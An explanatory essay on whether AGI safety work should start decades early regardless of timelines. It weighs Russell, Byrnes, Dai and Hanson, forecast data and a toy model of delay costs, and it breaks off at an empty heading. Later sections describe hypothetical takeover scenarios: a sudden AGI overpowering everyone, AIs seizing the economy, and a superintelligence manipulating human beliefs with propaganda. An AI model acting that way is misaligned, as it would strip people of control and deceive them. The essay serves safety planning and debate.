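# Does the case for starting AGI safety work decades early depend on short timelines?

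## What does it mean to start AGI safety work decades early?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do, though there is no agreement on exactly where the line falls. In Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain: hikers see it plainly from below but cannot tell exactly when they enter it. Some writers already count the best existing systems as AGI, but Ord sets a higher threshold. He thinks the point that matters for planning is when AI transforms civilisation, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress or by becoming able to take over from humanity.

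Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its makers or users intend. The worry is that an AGI with other aims may leave its supervisors no chance to correct the mistake if it outmatches them. Engineers do not yet have a dependable method of alignment. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reports in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence (a system far beyond human ability). AGI safety work consists of alignment research, along with policy work, institution-building and training people to help prevent a catastrophe from AGI.

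Some AGI safety work can start before anyone has built AGI. Testing safeguards on an AGI system has to wait until one exists, but universities can already train researchers, and diplomats can work out how one country might check that another is keeping a promise about AI. Tasks that can start early also tend to be slow. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have real impact, counting the contract, the writing and the wait for readers. AI governance, the study of how institutions should handle AI, took about a decade to become a field with hundreds of practitioners. When its founder, Allan Dafoe, first used the phrase, Ord did not understand it.

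Early work is safety work that people do thirty or more years before they expect AGI. Someone who did safety work in 2014 and expected AGI in 2050 was doing early work, even if AGI arrives in 2030. Lead time is the number of years from starting the safety work to having its results adopted. Warning time is the number of years between clear signs that AGI is near and its arrival. A ten-year lead time does little harm if the warning time is fifteen years, but a great deal if it is three.

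*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) adds two further terms for discussing threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Nearsightedness about time means that the more distant a threat is, the less clearly we see its form, which lowers the value of specific work on it now. Greater serial depth raises the value of starting now. Serial depth is the number of steps in a piece of research that people must finish one after another, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before they can start the next.

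Direct work is research or policy aimed at the danger itself, such as a method for catching an AI system in a lie. Capacity building increases the people, money, knowledge or influence available for direct work later. The difficulty of predicting what AGI will look like decades ahead hurts direct work more, because money and trained people can move to a new problem, while a safeguard built for the wrong kind of AI system mostly can't be reused.

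### Three beliefs about the date

A timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date AGI arrives, although people usually quote only a single year from it. Here, "long timelines" means the view that AGI is at least thirty years away. Ord relays an observation by Helen Toner, a writer on AI policy, that before ChatGPT, people with short timelines expected AGI in perhaps ten to twenty years and concluded that preparation should start at once. Those with long timelines saw no sign that AGI would arrive within thirty years and concluded that work on controlling it was premature. Many people who now hold "long" timelines expect human-level AI in ten or twenty years, which would once have counted as short.

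Someone who says there is no sign of AGI within thirty years is commenting on the evidence, and may hold any of at least three views. They may be certain that AGI is at least thirty years away. They may think thirty years is the median, so that AGI is as likely to come before then as to come later or never. Or they may not know when it will come. Here are invented numbers for each view.

| Years until AGI | Certainly thirty or more | Median of thirty | Date unknown |
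|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| 10–20 | 0% | 18% | 15% |
| 20–30 | 0% | 22% | 10% |
| 30–50 | 40% | 25% | 15% |
| 50–100 | 40% | 15% | 15% |
| Later or never | 20% | 10% | 20% |

Someone whose forecast matches the "median of thirty" column can truthfully say "I expect AGI in about thirty years" and still see a 10% chance that it comes within a decade. That 10% is, if anything, low. If the chance of AGI arriving were the same every year until it arrived, a median of thirty years would mean a yearly chance of about 2.3%, and a chance within ten years of 1 − 2^(−10/30), or about 21%. Someone who puts the ten-year chance at 10% must already think AGI is less likely to arrive in the early years than in later ones, which is reasonable if AGI needs discoveries that nobody has made. To put it at zero, they would need the much stronger belief that no discovery or burst of investment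 could bring AGI within the decade.

The "date unknown" column also has a median of thirty years, but its chance of AGI in the first decade is two and a half times as high. Someone else who did not know the date could reasonably choose quite different numbers, but not knowing the date cannot justify a zero for the first decade.

### Two senses of "depend"

People who ask whether the case for early work depends on short timelines may want to know whether someone who rejects short timelines has any reason to support early work. Or they may accept that some early work is justified and want to know whether the amount and kind should depend on when AGI is expected.

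A hypothetical funder who expects AGI in ten years might spend $10 million a year on safety, mostly on testing current models. If the same funder expected AGI in forty years, it might spend $2 million a year, mostly on training researchers. Early work is justified for this funder in both cases, but the amount and kind of work depend on the timeline.

Evidence that most safety money would do more good later is a reason to spend less now, but it is a reason to spend nothing only if even the best use of the first dollar would do more good later. Of the three beliefs, certainty that AGI is thirty years away makes early work hardest to justify, because it rules out AGI coming soon. A person with a thirty-year median can still defend early work by pointing to the chance that AGI comes soon.

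### How the forecasts moved

In 2014, it was ordinary to forecast roughly human-level AI in about thirty years. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, in which the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. The median was 2050 among a subgroup drawn from the "Top 100" researchers in AI. Ord concluded that most of the risk from AI was about 25 to 35 years away.

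Expected timelines to AGI then shortened quickly. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, the average forecast fell from about fifty years to about five over a five-year period, according to a graph Ord reproduces for Forethought. In large surveys of AI researchers, timelines shortened by about 30% between 2022 and 2023, though individual researchers still differed greatly.

Even recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics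 problems, by the end of 2026; by September it had scored 94%. But most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that none has appeared.

In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI reached that milestone in September 2026, less than two years after the survey, by solving a Millennium Prize problem. This is a single, striking example from a field where AI has progressed unusually fast, so it does not discredit every thirty-year forecast, but it does make certainty about the next thirty years hard to defend.

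The most widely quoted measure of the pace of AI progress is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Researchers estimate how long a human expert takes to complete each task in a collection made up largely of software work. For each AI system, they then fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. The system's time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI models were rapidly improving at skills that matter for AI research and development, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure.

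Most forecasts of this measure were also too slow. Most forecasters in Todd's review expected models to reach a time horizon of 3 hours, at a stricter success rate of 80%, by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, guessed in January that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. The longest in January was about 5 hours, and time horizons on software tasks had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019. By March one model had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, and Cotra called the guess much too conservative. The margin was wide because METR's collection had few very long tasks and the best models could already do nearly all the others.

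People disagree about how much time horizons help predict the date of AGI, since nobody knows what length of task would amount to AGI. Success on most of METR's tasks is also easy to check, unlike success in much human work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement in METR's November update. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measure with figures that OpenAI and Google released on their own internal work. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

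People who read this evidence closely still disagree about the date, but the dates they debate are nearer than in 2014. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect that in 2027 AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers, if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, previously guessed most of a decade or more, but now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

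Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is among the more cautious. In the conversation *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave a 10 to 20% chance that AI research becomes self-reinforcing and produces an explosion of progress within three years. His median for full automation is 2040. These forecasts concern somewhat different thresholds, so the gaps between them are approximate.

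Few forecasters now expect AGI to be thirty years away, though people still leave that possibility open. Even Erdil, whom Ord chose as a good example of someone with long timelines, has a median only fourteen years away. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100, so he must put between a tenth and half of his probability on dates more than thirty years away.

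Some people still expect AGI to take thirty years or more, and they need to know what to do about it. Others want to judge the people who took up AGI safety in 2014 or earlier. A fair judgement has to start from what those people could have known at the time, when the median forecast for AGI was some decades away. The speed of progress since then does not by itself show whether their decision was good.

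The thirty-year case also helps show what the argument for early work depends on. If early work is justified even for someone who is certain that AGI is thirty years away, its advocates don't have to agree on dates to decide whether to begin. Otherwise, anyone who recommends starting decades ahead is relying on a forecast and needs to defend it.

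## What is the argument for starting decades ahead, and which of its premises need AGI to be near?

Some of the best-known advocates of early work have said that they are not predicting AGI soon. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked AI researchers when they thought superintelligence would arrive. About two thirds chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni treated that as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. But Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had been warning about that threat, was among those who chose "more than 25 years".

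Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), objected that Etzioni had asked only about dates. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier asked leading AI researchers about the danger itself. More than half saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad for humanity, though most also thought it was probably decades away. Dafoe and Russell added that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore climate change. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Etzioni's main target, Bostrom had said that his case did not rely on an imminent breakthrough. He even thought the surveyed experts gave too little probability to late dates.

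Russell and Bostrom wanted work to start early without expecting AGI soon. Their argument could still depend on AGI being near, because people sometimes reject a premise that their own argument needs.

### An asteroid and an alien fleet

The simplest version of the argument is a rule about deadlines. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), argues that the right time to worry about a danger depends both on when it will arrive and on how long preparation will take. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, governments would start an emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, because they couldn't know how much time they needed. If the job took twenty years, they could begin as late as 2049, but if it took sixty, they would already be late. Cryptographers use a similar rule, Mosca's inequality, to decide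 when to replace codes that a quantum computer could break.

Russell was answering Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who had compared fear of superintelligence to fear of overpopulation on Mars. Russell thought a fairer comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

An earlier version has aliens instead of the asteroid. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (2014), a newspaper article, Hawking, Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek imagined a message from a superior alien civilisation that expected to arrive in "a few decades". They doubted that humanity would just ask the aliens to call when they got here, but thought the world was treating AI more or less that way. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, retells the story with the aliens due in fifty years and their ships already visible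 through telescopes, a little closer each year.

Both stories count against the view that distance alone is a reason to wait. The asteroid is certainly fifty years away, and starting now still looks sensible. But the stories make the case look easier than it is. Engineers would know roughly what they had to push, because astronomers can measure an asteroid's orbit decades ahead and estimate its mass, whereas nobody can measure an AGI that does not exist. The aliens are a closer match in this respect, which also makes it harder to say what anyone should do about them in the first year.

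AGI also differs from both because people have to build it, whereas an asteroid arrives whatever they do. People therefore have some influence over what kind of AGI they get, which strengthens the case for early work.

### Byrnes's three reasons

Byrnes works on "brain-like" AGI, meaning AI that would learn and plan roughly as a human brain does. He accepts that a lot of safety work will have to wait until people know more about the design, and Robin Hanson and other critics of early work would say that much more of it has to wait. But Byrnes thinks people should do whatever they can now, even if AGI is still many decades away. He himself guesses in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) that superintelligent brain-like AGI will arrive in 5 to 25 years, though he adds that it could just as well come sooner or later.

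Byrnes's first reason is that early findings can influence which kind of AGI people build. There may be several routes to AGI, and researchers are already choosing between them, mostly based on which project will get them a job, a promotion or a good publication. Someone who chooses this way only moves the field a little faster along the path it was already taking. Byrnes would rather people first work out which kind of AGI they want, then try to make that kind arrive before the worse ones. This is differential technological development, which means speeding up safer technologies relative to more dangerous ones.

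Russell wants researchers to rebuild AI on a different foundation. In what he calls the standard model, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. He thinks this is bad engineering because people cannot write down everything they care about. If he is right, the change will be easier before companies have spent decades building on the standard model. Byrnes says he has only preliminary ideas about what to speed up, and would begin with research that helps people choose, such as finding out whether brain-like AGI would be especially prone to catastrophic accidents.

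The second reason is that nobody knows how long the safety research will take, or even whether the problem has a solution. Byrnes's model of good practice is the physicist Enrico Fermi, who worked out how to control a nuclear chain reaction with neutron-absorbing rods before building the first reactor. Byrnes likewise wants a solution to be ready before AGI is built. He thinks even a vague solution would be more useful ten years before AGI than at the last minute, and more useful still twenty years before.

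Fermi's control rods are good evidence for having the safeguard before the machine, but weaker evidence for starting decades ahead. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction in September 1933, and Fermi's reactor first ran in December 1942, so inventing the rods took no more than about nine years. An AGI developer who followed Fermi's example would finish the safety work before switching anything on, but might not start it thirty years early.

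Byrnes's third reason is that researchers can take a very long time to agree, and a safety method only helps if the people who build AGI use it. Engineers knew how to keep a reactor under control long before Chernobyl, but the accident happened because people at the plant did not follow the best practice of the time. Byrnes doubts that a correct proof that a popular AGI design was unsafe would promptly persuade everyone who had staked a career on the design to drop it. Mathematicians sometimes change their minds that quickly, but scientists took decades to accept evolution and plate tectonics. Supporters had to refine the arguments, collect evidence and write textbooks, and some opponents held out until they died. Legislation would still require persuading politicians, and also most AI developers, because no government could find every secret laboratory.

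Plate tectonics is an awkward example, though, because a few years of good data may have mattered more than fifty years of argument. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, but most geologists accepted the idea only in the 1960s, after surveys of the ocean floor had produced new evidence. They then changed their minds fairly quickly. If AI researchers behave like those geologists, starting early to persuade them will achieve less than the fifty-year delay suggests, and starting early to collect evidence will achieve more.

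### A century of philosophy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about alignment, has argued for a much longer lead time than Byrnes's argument requires. Dai thinks the safest approaches to alignment require answers to several hard philosophical problems. For example, an AI system that acts on people's values may need an account of what those values are and how they should change as people learn more. Dai suspects that such problems could take a century to solve even if people start now. If so, people who waited for a clear ten-year warning would have almost no hope of solving them in time.

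Dai did not base this view on a belief in short timelines. In the same discussion, he said he knew of no really good argument that AGI would arrive within the next few decades. Hanson, arguing against Dai, doubted that solving philosophical problems would help much.

If the philosophy really takes a hundred years, an early start makes the difference between success and failure only if AGI is about a century away. If AGI arrives in forty years, people who start now will be sixty years short of an answer, and people who start in fifteen years will be seventy-five years short. Dai's argument therefore suits people with very long timelines best. It applies to nearer dates only if part of an answer is useful, which it may well be, since a few clear results about which questions matter could stop a developer from building a mistaken answer into an AGI.

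Dai also concluded that people should look now for approaches that are equally safe without the philosophy, since it may take too long. This conclusion is stronger if AGI is nearer.

### The argument in six premises

Put together, the reasons that Russell, Byrnes and Dai give come to something like this:

1. People will probably build AGI at some point, and an AGI that its makers cannot align could cause a catastrophe.
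2. People can do useful safety work now, and some of the results will still apply to AGI when it arrives.
3. Preparing for AGI may take decades, because the research may be slow and persuading people to use it may be slower.
4. Clear signs that AGI is near may come too late to leave that much time.
5. Extra people and money later cannot fully make up for the lost years.
6. Choices that researchers make today affect which kind of AGI arrives, and their successors will find those choices hard to reverse.

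Therefore some AGI safety work should start now, even if AGI is decades away.

The argument does not need all six premises. Three of them together give one reason to start early: preparation is slow, warning will come late, and later effort cannot make up for lost years. If any of these three is false, this reason does not rule out waiting. The influence of today's choices is a separate reason to start, and it would be enough by itself if the danger is real and there is useful work to do. The argument concludes only that work should begin, and does not settle how much or what kind.

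None of the premises gives a date for AGI. But two of them, that today's results will stay valuable and that today's choices will have influence, become harder to believe the further away AGI is.

### Will AGI come, and will today's results still apply?

The first premise requires only that people build AGI eventually. It is false if AGI is impossible, or if humanity decides never to build it. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a report by a panel of AI researchers, suggested that superhuman robots were probably not possible. Russell complains that the panel gave no evidence, and finds it strange for researchers to defend their field by promising that it will fail at its own goal. In Etzioni's survey, about three quarters of the researchers thought superintelligence would come at some point.

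The premise would also be false if AGI turned out to be easy to control. The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker has argued that advanced societies have a culture of safety that will handle any serious risk from AI. Russell answers that a culture of safety consists of people who notice how a technology could fail and find ways to prevent it, which is what AI safety researchers are trying to do. This is a good answer to someone who wants no safety work at all, but a weaker one to someone who wants the work done later, because most safety engineers, in aviation for instance, work on machines that already exist or soon will.

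How likely a catastrophe must be to justify preparing for it depends on what the preparation costs. A few salaries are a very small expense compared with human extinction, so advocates of early work don't need to be sure the catastrophe will happen. Byrnes harshly criticizes people who talk as though nobody should prepare for a disaster until it is more than 99.9% certain. Homeowners buy fire insurance when a fire is much less likely than that.

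The second premise, that some of today's results will still apply, assumes that the problem will keep roughly its present form. A distant date weakens this premise more than the others because of what Ord called nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing what form a threat will take when it is still far off.

Byrnes's own field shows how results can fail to carry over. Today's chatbots mostly follow instructions in a common-sense way, and Byrnes thinks this is because they learn largely by imitating human-written text. A brain-like AGI would instead learn from a reward function, which is code that scores what happens to the system as good or bad, much as pain and hunger do for an animal. Byrnes argues that methods that depend on imitation would not work on it. If brain-like AGI arrives in thirty years, much of today's safety work on chatbots may be useless.

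Byrnes's research, by contrast, is worth more if AGI is not near. He grants that if developers could reach AGI within about five years by extending today's methods, there would almost certainly be no need to think about brain-like AGI. A funder with very short timelines should probably pass his work over, while one who expects AGI in thirty years has more reason to fund it.

Since nobody knows which design will succeed, Byrnes would prepare for several. Someone in 1870 might have guessed that flying machines would look like birds, like airships, or like neither. Each guess would have been partly right. The Wright brothers studied large soaring birds but left out the flapping, took the propeller from airships, and invented a lot themselves. A safety engineer who had started from any of the three guesses might have learned something useful, though the example doesn't show how much.

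Descriptions of the problem seem to last longer than methods for solving it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines that pursue an objective other than the one their makers really wanted. In 2016, Dafoe and Russell cited that warning as a clear statement of a problem that was still unsolved, even though computers had changed greatly since Wiener wrote.

### How slow is preparation, and how much warning will there be?

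The third premise, about slow preparation, doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, because it concerns only how long the research takes. It doesn't require certainty that the research will take decades. A 20% chance of that may be reason enough to start, just as governments would start work on deflecting the asteroid without knowing how hard that would be.

The evidence for a long lead time is thin. Wiener's problem has been open since 1960, but hardly anyone worked on it for most of that time, so its age tells us little about how long a serious effort would take. Safety research might also go much faster once people have a real AGI design to test. Persuading people might be quicker than it was in geology, because if only a handful of companies can afford to build AGI, a safety researcher may have to convince a few hundred people instead of a whole profession. But someone who expects AGI in fifty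 years cannot know who those people will be, and has to work through teachers, textbooks and public opinion, which takes longer.

Early work could be useful even if alignment turns out to be impossible. A convincing proof of impossibility would be a strong reason not to build AGI, and governments would need years to agree on a ban.

The fourth premise, that clear signs may come too late, requires uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, but it doesn't require AGI to be near. Someone who knows that AGI will arrive in exactly sixty years, and thinks preparation takes thirty at most, can wait thirty years and still finish on time. But if the sixty-year estimate could be off by forty, AGI might arrive in twenty years, so waiting isn't safe. Great confidence in long timelines therefore weakens this premise, though most people who expect AGI to be far away have no good reason to be that confident.

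Dafoe and Russell use nuclear physics to show how short a warning can be. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the world's leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard thought of the chain reaction less than 24 hours later, and physicists had detailed designs for reactors and weapons within a few years. The example shows that an eminent expert can be completely wrong about what is coming, but not how often that happens, since few people remember the many inventions that experts dismissed and that never came. AGI might also arrive in visible stages, with plenty of published measurements along the way, which would give people much more warning than Rutherford had of nuclear power.

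The fifth premise, that later effort cannot fully replace lost years, depends on safety research having many steps that must be done one after another. If ten times as many researchers could finish the same work in a tenth of the time, a delay would do little harm whether AGI was twenty or eighty years away.

### Can anyone steer towards a safer kind of AGI?

The sixth premise refers to today only as the time when the choice is made. It assumes that more than one kind of AGI is feasible, that someone can tell which is safer, and that people who know this can change what the field does.

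Any of these could be false. Perhaps only one route to AGI works, and everyone will end up on it. Perhaps researchers will misjudge which route is safer and speed up the wrong one, so that their early work does harm. Or commercial pressure may be too strong. Byrnes points out that a company that kept pausing its AGI to check its motives could lose to a careless competitor that let its own run at full speed. A safer kind of AGI therefore has to be nearly as useful as the dangerous kind, or some authority has to hold the careless company back.

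Steering the field also works best when AGI is neither very near nor very far away. If AGI is three years away, companies have already spent their money and can hardly start again with a new design. If it is a hundred years away, the field will probably change direction several times before then, and a choice made today will have little effect on where it ends up. In between, a modest effort can still matter. Nobody knows where that range begins and ends, but it could easily include AGI thirty years from now, particularly if chips, software and university courses commit people to one design for a generation.

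### What a fifteen-year delay would cost

An invented example shows how the harm from waiting depends on when AGI arrives. Suppose the safety research takes 10 years with probability 0.5, 25 years with probability 0.3 and 50 years with probability 0.2. One group of researchers starts now and another starts in 15 years. Both work at the same speed, and a group succeeds if it finishes by the time AGI arrives.

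| Years until AGI | Chance of finishing in time, starting now | Chance, starting in 15 years | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 60 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

If AGI is 30 years away, for instance, the group that starts now has a 0.8 probability of finishing in time, because it will finish if the research takes either 10 or 25 years. The later group has only 15 years, so it will finish in time only if the research takes 10. If AGI is 100 years away, even the later group has 85 years and is certain to finish in time.

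In general, if F(t) is the chance that the research takes t years or less, and AGI arrives in T years, a 15-year delay reduces the chance of finishing in time by F(T) − F(T − 15). This is the chance that research started now would finish in the last 15 years before AGI. The case for starting early therefore doesn't require short timelines, but it doesn't hold if AGI is too far away. In this example, a 15-year delay doesn't reduce the chance of finishing in time if AGI is at least 65 years away.

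The harm from delay also doesn't fall steadily up to that point. If AGI is 45 years away, both groups succeed when the research takes 10 or 25 years and both fail when it takes 50, so delay makes no difference. This happens only because the example allows just three possible research lengths. With a smoother spread of lengths, delay would do some harm here too. Delay also does no harm if AGI is five years away, for the more serious reason that neither group can finish. A project that needs at least ten years is then a poor use of anyone's time.

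Byrnes's point about slow agreement weakens the case for an early start for people who expect AGI soon and strengthens it for people who expect AGI in thirty years. Suppose AI developers need another 20 years to accept and adopt the results after the research is finished. The three possible lead times become 30, 45 and 70 years. If AGI is ten years away, both groups fail and the delay makes no difference. If it is thirty years away, the group that starts now has an even chance of success and the later group has none, so the delay lowers the chance of success by 0.5 instead of 0.3.

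One person in the earlier table of beliefs is certain that AGI is at least thirty years away. If all the years within each range of that table are equally likely, a fifteen-year delay lowers this person's chance of being ready by about 8 percentage points when only the research takes time, and by about 23 points when adoption takes 20 years as well. This person gives no weight to AGI arriving soon, so the whole loss comes from the length of the preparation.

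These figures depend entirely on the invented probabilities. Someone who thought the research would take at most ten years would see no harm in waiting if AGI were at least thirty years away and the results were adopted immediately. The example also assumes that the two groups are equally able. A group that starts in 15 years would probably know more about AI and might choose better problems from the beginning.

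## Why not wait until more is known?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks people who start later will gain more from studying real AI systems than they lose by having fewer years to work. He had argued with AI safety researchers for over a decade before asking them, in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), what he was missing. He accepts that AI could do real damage but objects to paying for most of the protection now.

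### The case for waiting

If AI develops as broad technologies such as energy and transport usually have, Hanson argues, many competing firms will sell systems of similar ability at similar prices, and the systems will improve no faster than customers can find uses for them. People will mostly deal with problems as they appear. A taxi firm whose scheduling AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole company or an army could do more damage before its owners cut off its supplies, but human managers and generals have rebelled before, and Hanson thinks the usual safeguards against coups are good enough. Where an accident could hurt bystanders, as with a self-driving car, he would rely on liability insurance.

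Hanson also thinks that waiting has advantages. Controlling a system has usually depended on knowing in detail how it does its job, and nobody can know that about a system that doesn't exist. In aviation, for example, after two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, engineers put a fuselage in a water tank, changed the pressure repeatedly until the metal burst, and traced the crashes to fatigue. Someone who worried about air safety in 1914, when aircraft were mostly wood and cloth, could hardly have found that out by thinking. Hanson's critics would answer that other aircraft kept flying while the engineers worked, whereas an accident with AGI might leave nobody to investigate it.

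Hanson's other reason is that money invested today can pay for far more analysis later. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, $1 million grows to about $4.3 million in thirty years. Even if researchers' pay rises by 2% a year, the fund will then buy about 2.4 times as many years of research as it would now.

Robin Hanson said in a 2019 interview (AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*) that people should usually wait until a problem appears "in a substantial form" before trying to deal with it. He allowed exceptions, but wanted an argument that AI was one. He thought AI was probably at least a century away and, according to AI Impacts' summary, that it was too early even to build up a field of researchers.

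People who are much more worried than Hanson share some of his reasoning. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. He also thought planning "in a vacuum" was very hard, since most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. Altman has a commercial interest in that view, but researchers without one also want access to the newest systems. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that many feel they have to join a company to study the best models, and that work done without those models can seem less relevant.

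In a comment under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 post by the AI company Conjecture, Paul Christiano estimated that work done closer to catastrophe would be at least ten times as valuable as most of the safety community's work had been. If he is right, and savings grow as in the investment example, a dollar saved for thirty years would do about 24 times as much good as a dollar spent today.

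Christiano, though, was asking how much harm people do by speeding up AI. He suggested that losing a year now might be acceptable in exchange for an extra half-year later, when each year is worth twice as much. He still thought faster progress was probably harmful by 2023. He also said that the average gap was smaller than tenfold, presumably because a few early projects were worth much more than the rest. A funder who can identify those projects has less reason to wait than the tenfold figure suggests.

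The gap may also differ between kinds of work. *You should delay engineering heavy research*, by a safety researcher, recommends postponing work that takes a lot of engineering, but makes an exception for influencing policy and introducing research agendas, because ideas take time to spread. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) gives a reason some early research could gain value. If AI systems eventually do most of the research and people have to supervise it, each bit of understanding people build today might be worth ten times as much in research output later. In a simpler model, where the AI's work is just added to what people have done, today's research hardly matters. Nobody yet knows which model is more accurate.

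Hanson does want some work to start early. In 2019, while insisting that AGI was nowhere near, he wrote that for any problem people will eventually want to work on, "a few people should work on it now" so that they can tell everyone else when the problem is getting close. He therefore agrees with Russell and Byrnes that early work is justified without short timelines, but he disagrees about how much.

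### Saving money and saving researchers

Hanson made that remark in a discussion with Wei Dai, under Dai's post *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* (2019). Dai replied to the financial argument by saying that researchers can't be saved like money. If a researcher does no alignment work this year, that doesn't create an extra researcher in thirty years. Someone who is 30 now and expects AGI in forty years would be 70 when it arrives, so their real choice is between safety work and other work today.

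A funder has more freedom, but Dai thought saving would do less good than Hanson expected. Once the danger is obvious, plenty of other people will offer money, and one more fund will add little. Alignment researchers were already complaining in 2019 that the field lacked talent more than money. If that is still true when the danger becomes obvious, a funder who has saved for thirty years will have to hire from the same small group as everyone else.

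Hanson answered that there was nothing to discuss unless somebody had money or people to move. Dai agreed that money and people could be moved, for example to another good cause. A researcher would then be comparing safety work with the other work they could do this year. Christiano's tenfold gap doesn't decide that choice, because safety work done now may be worth a tenth as much as later safety work and still be worth more than the researcher's other options.

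If skilled people will be the scarce resource, an early funder might do best to train some. Hanson's long timeline matters here because a field founded a century before AGI has to replace all its members several times before they are needed, while one founded forty years ahead can still have its first students in senior posts when AGI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* adds that some work aimed at later dates would suffer from delay, such as building a community of safety researchers in China, which would probably take a long time.

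### Urgency without a sudden takeover

Hanson knows of one scenario that would justify a large early effort. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has described a world of weak, slowly improving computers in which a single AGI suddenly appears and overpowers everyone. People call this "foom". There would be few signs beforehand, so any protection would have to be ready in advance.

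Hanson thinks Yudkowsky's scenario of sudden AI progress is very unlikely, because progress would have to be unusually "lumpy", meaning that it came from a few huge discoveries instead of many small ones. He argues that small lumps in particular areas add up to fairly smooth progress across a field as broad as "mental tasks". In 2022 he saw competing AI systems with similar abilities, all improving gradually. He didn't mind a few people with small budgets studying the sudden case, but he was puzzled that so many AI risk experts rejected Yudkowsky's scenario and still thought the work was urgent.

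Dai's post, which he had drafted in 2017, gives four reasons why they might:

- Property rights may not survive once AIs are far more capable than people, even if many AIs share the power.
- Making an AI aligned may make it more expensive to design and run, so if unaligned AIs come first, aligned ones may never catch up.
- AIs may take over the economy at a pace that is slow for them but fast for people, who could be left with a tiny share even if the law still protects what they own.
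- By the time human-level AI makes the difficulty of alignment obvious, superintelligence may be close, and it could use propaganda or clever philosophy to change what people believe and want.

The point about property rights implies that the danger is greater, but it doesn't show that anyone must start early. If people had twenty years to prepare after the first signs, they could use that time to protect their property. The other three points affect when to start, because they describe ways a gradual change could still leave too little time between noticing the problem and losing control of it.

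The weakest argument may be the one about cost. Another commenter pointed out that a completely uncontrollable AI is no use to anyone, so companies will have to solve part of the problem to have something to sell. But a customer who wants an obedient accounting system may not pay extra for one whose values would still be safe if it ran the economy, and Dai was worried about that harder part.

None of the four requires AGI to be near. They would apply equally to an AGI built in 2035 or in 2095.

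Hanson replied that even if things change fast, waiting makes sense as long as people get enough warning and can move resources to the problem quickly enough. He also believed that total resources matter more than time, which would make a late rush of money more effective. His reply narrows the question of whether to wait largely to how much warning people will get, and sudden progress is only one of the things that could shorten that warning.

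Suppose sudden and gradual progress are equally likely, and gradual progress will bring ten times as much funding once people see the danger. One commenter argued that money available today should then go to the sudden case, since more reluctant funders can pay for the gradual one later. On this reasoning, even someone who thinks Hanson is probably right would start some work now and choose projects that assume little warning.

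### Would people act on problems they could see?

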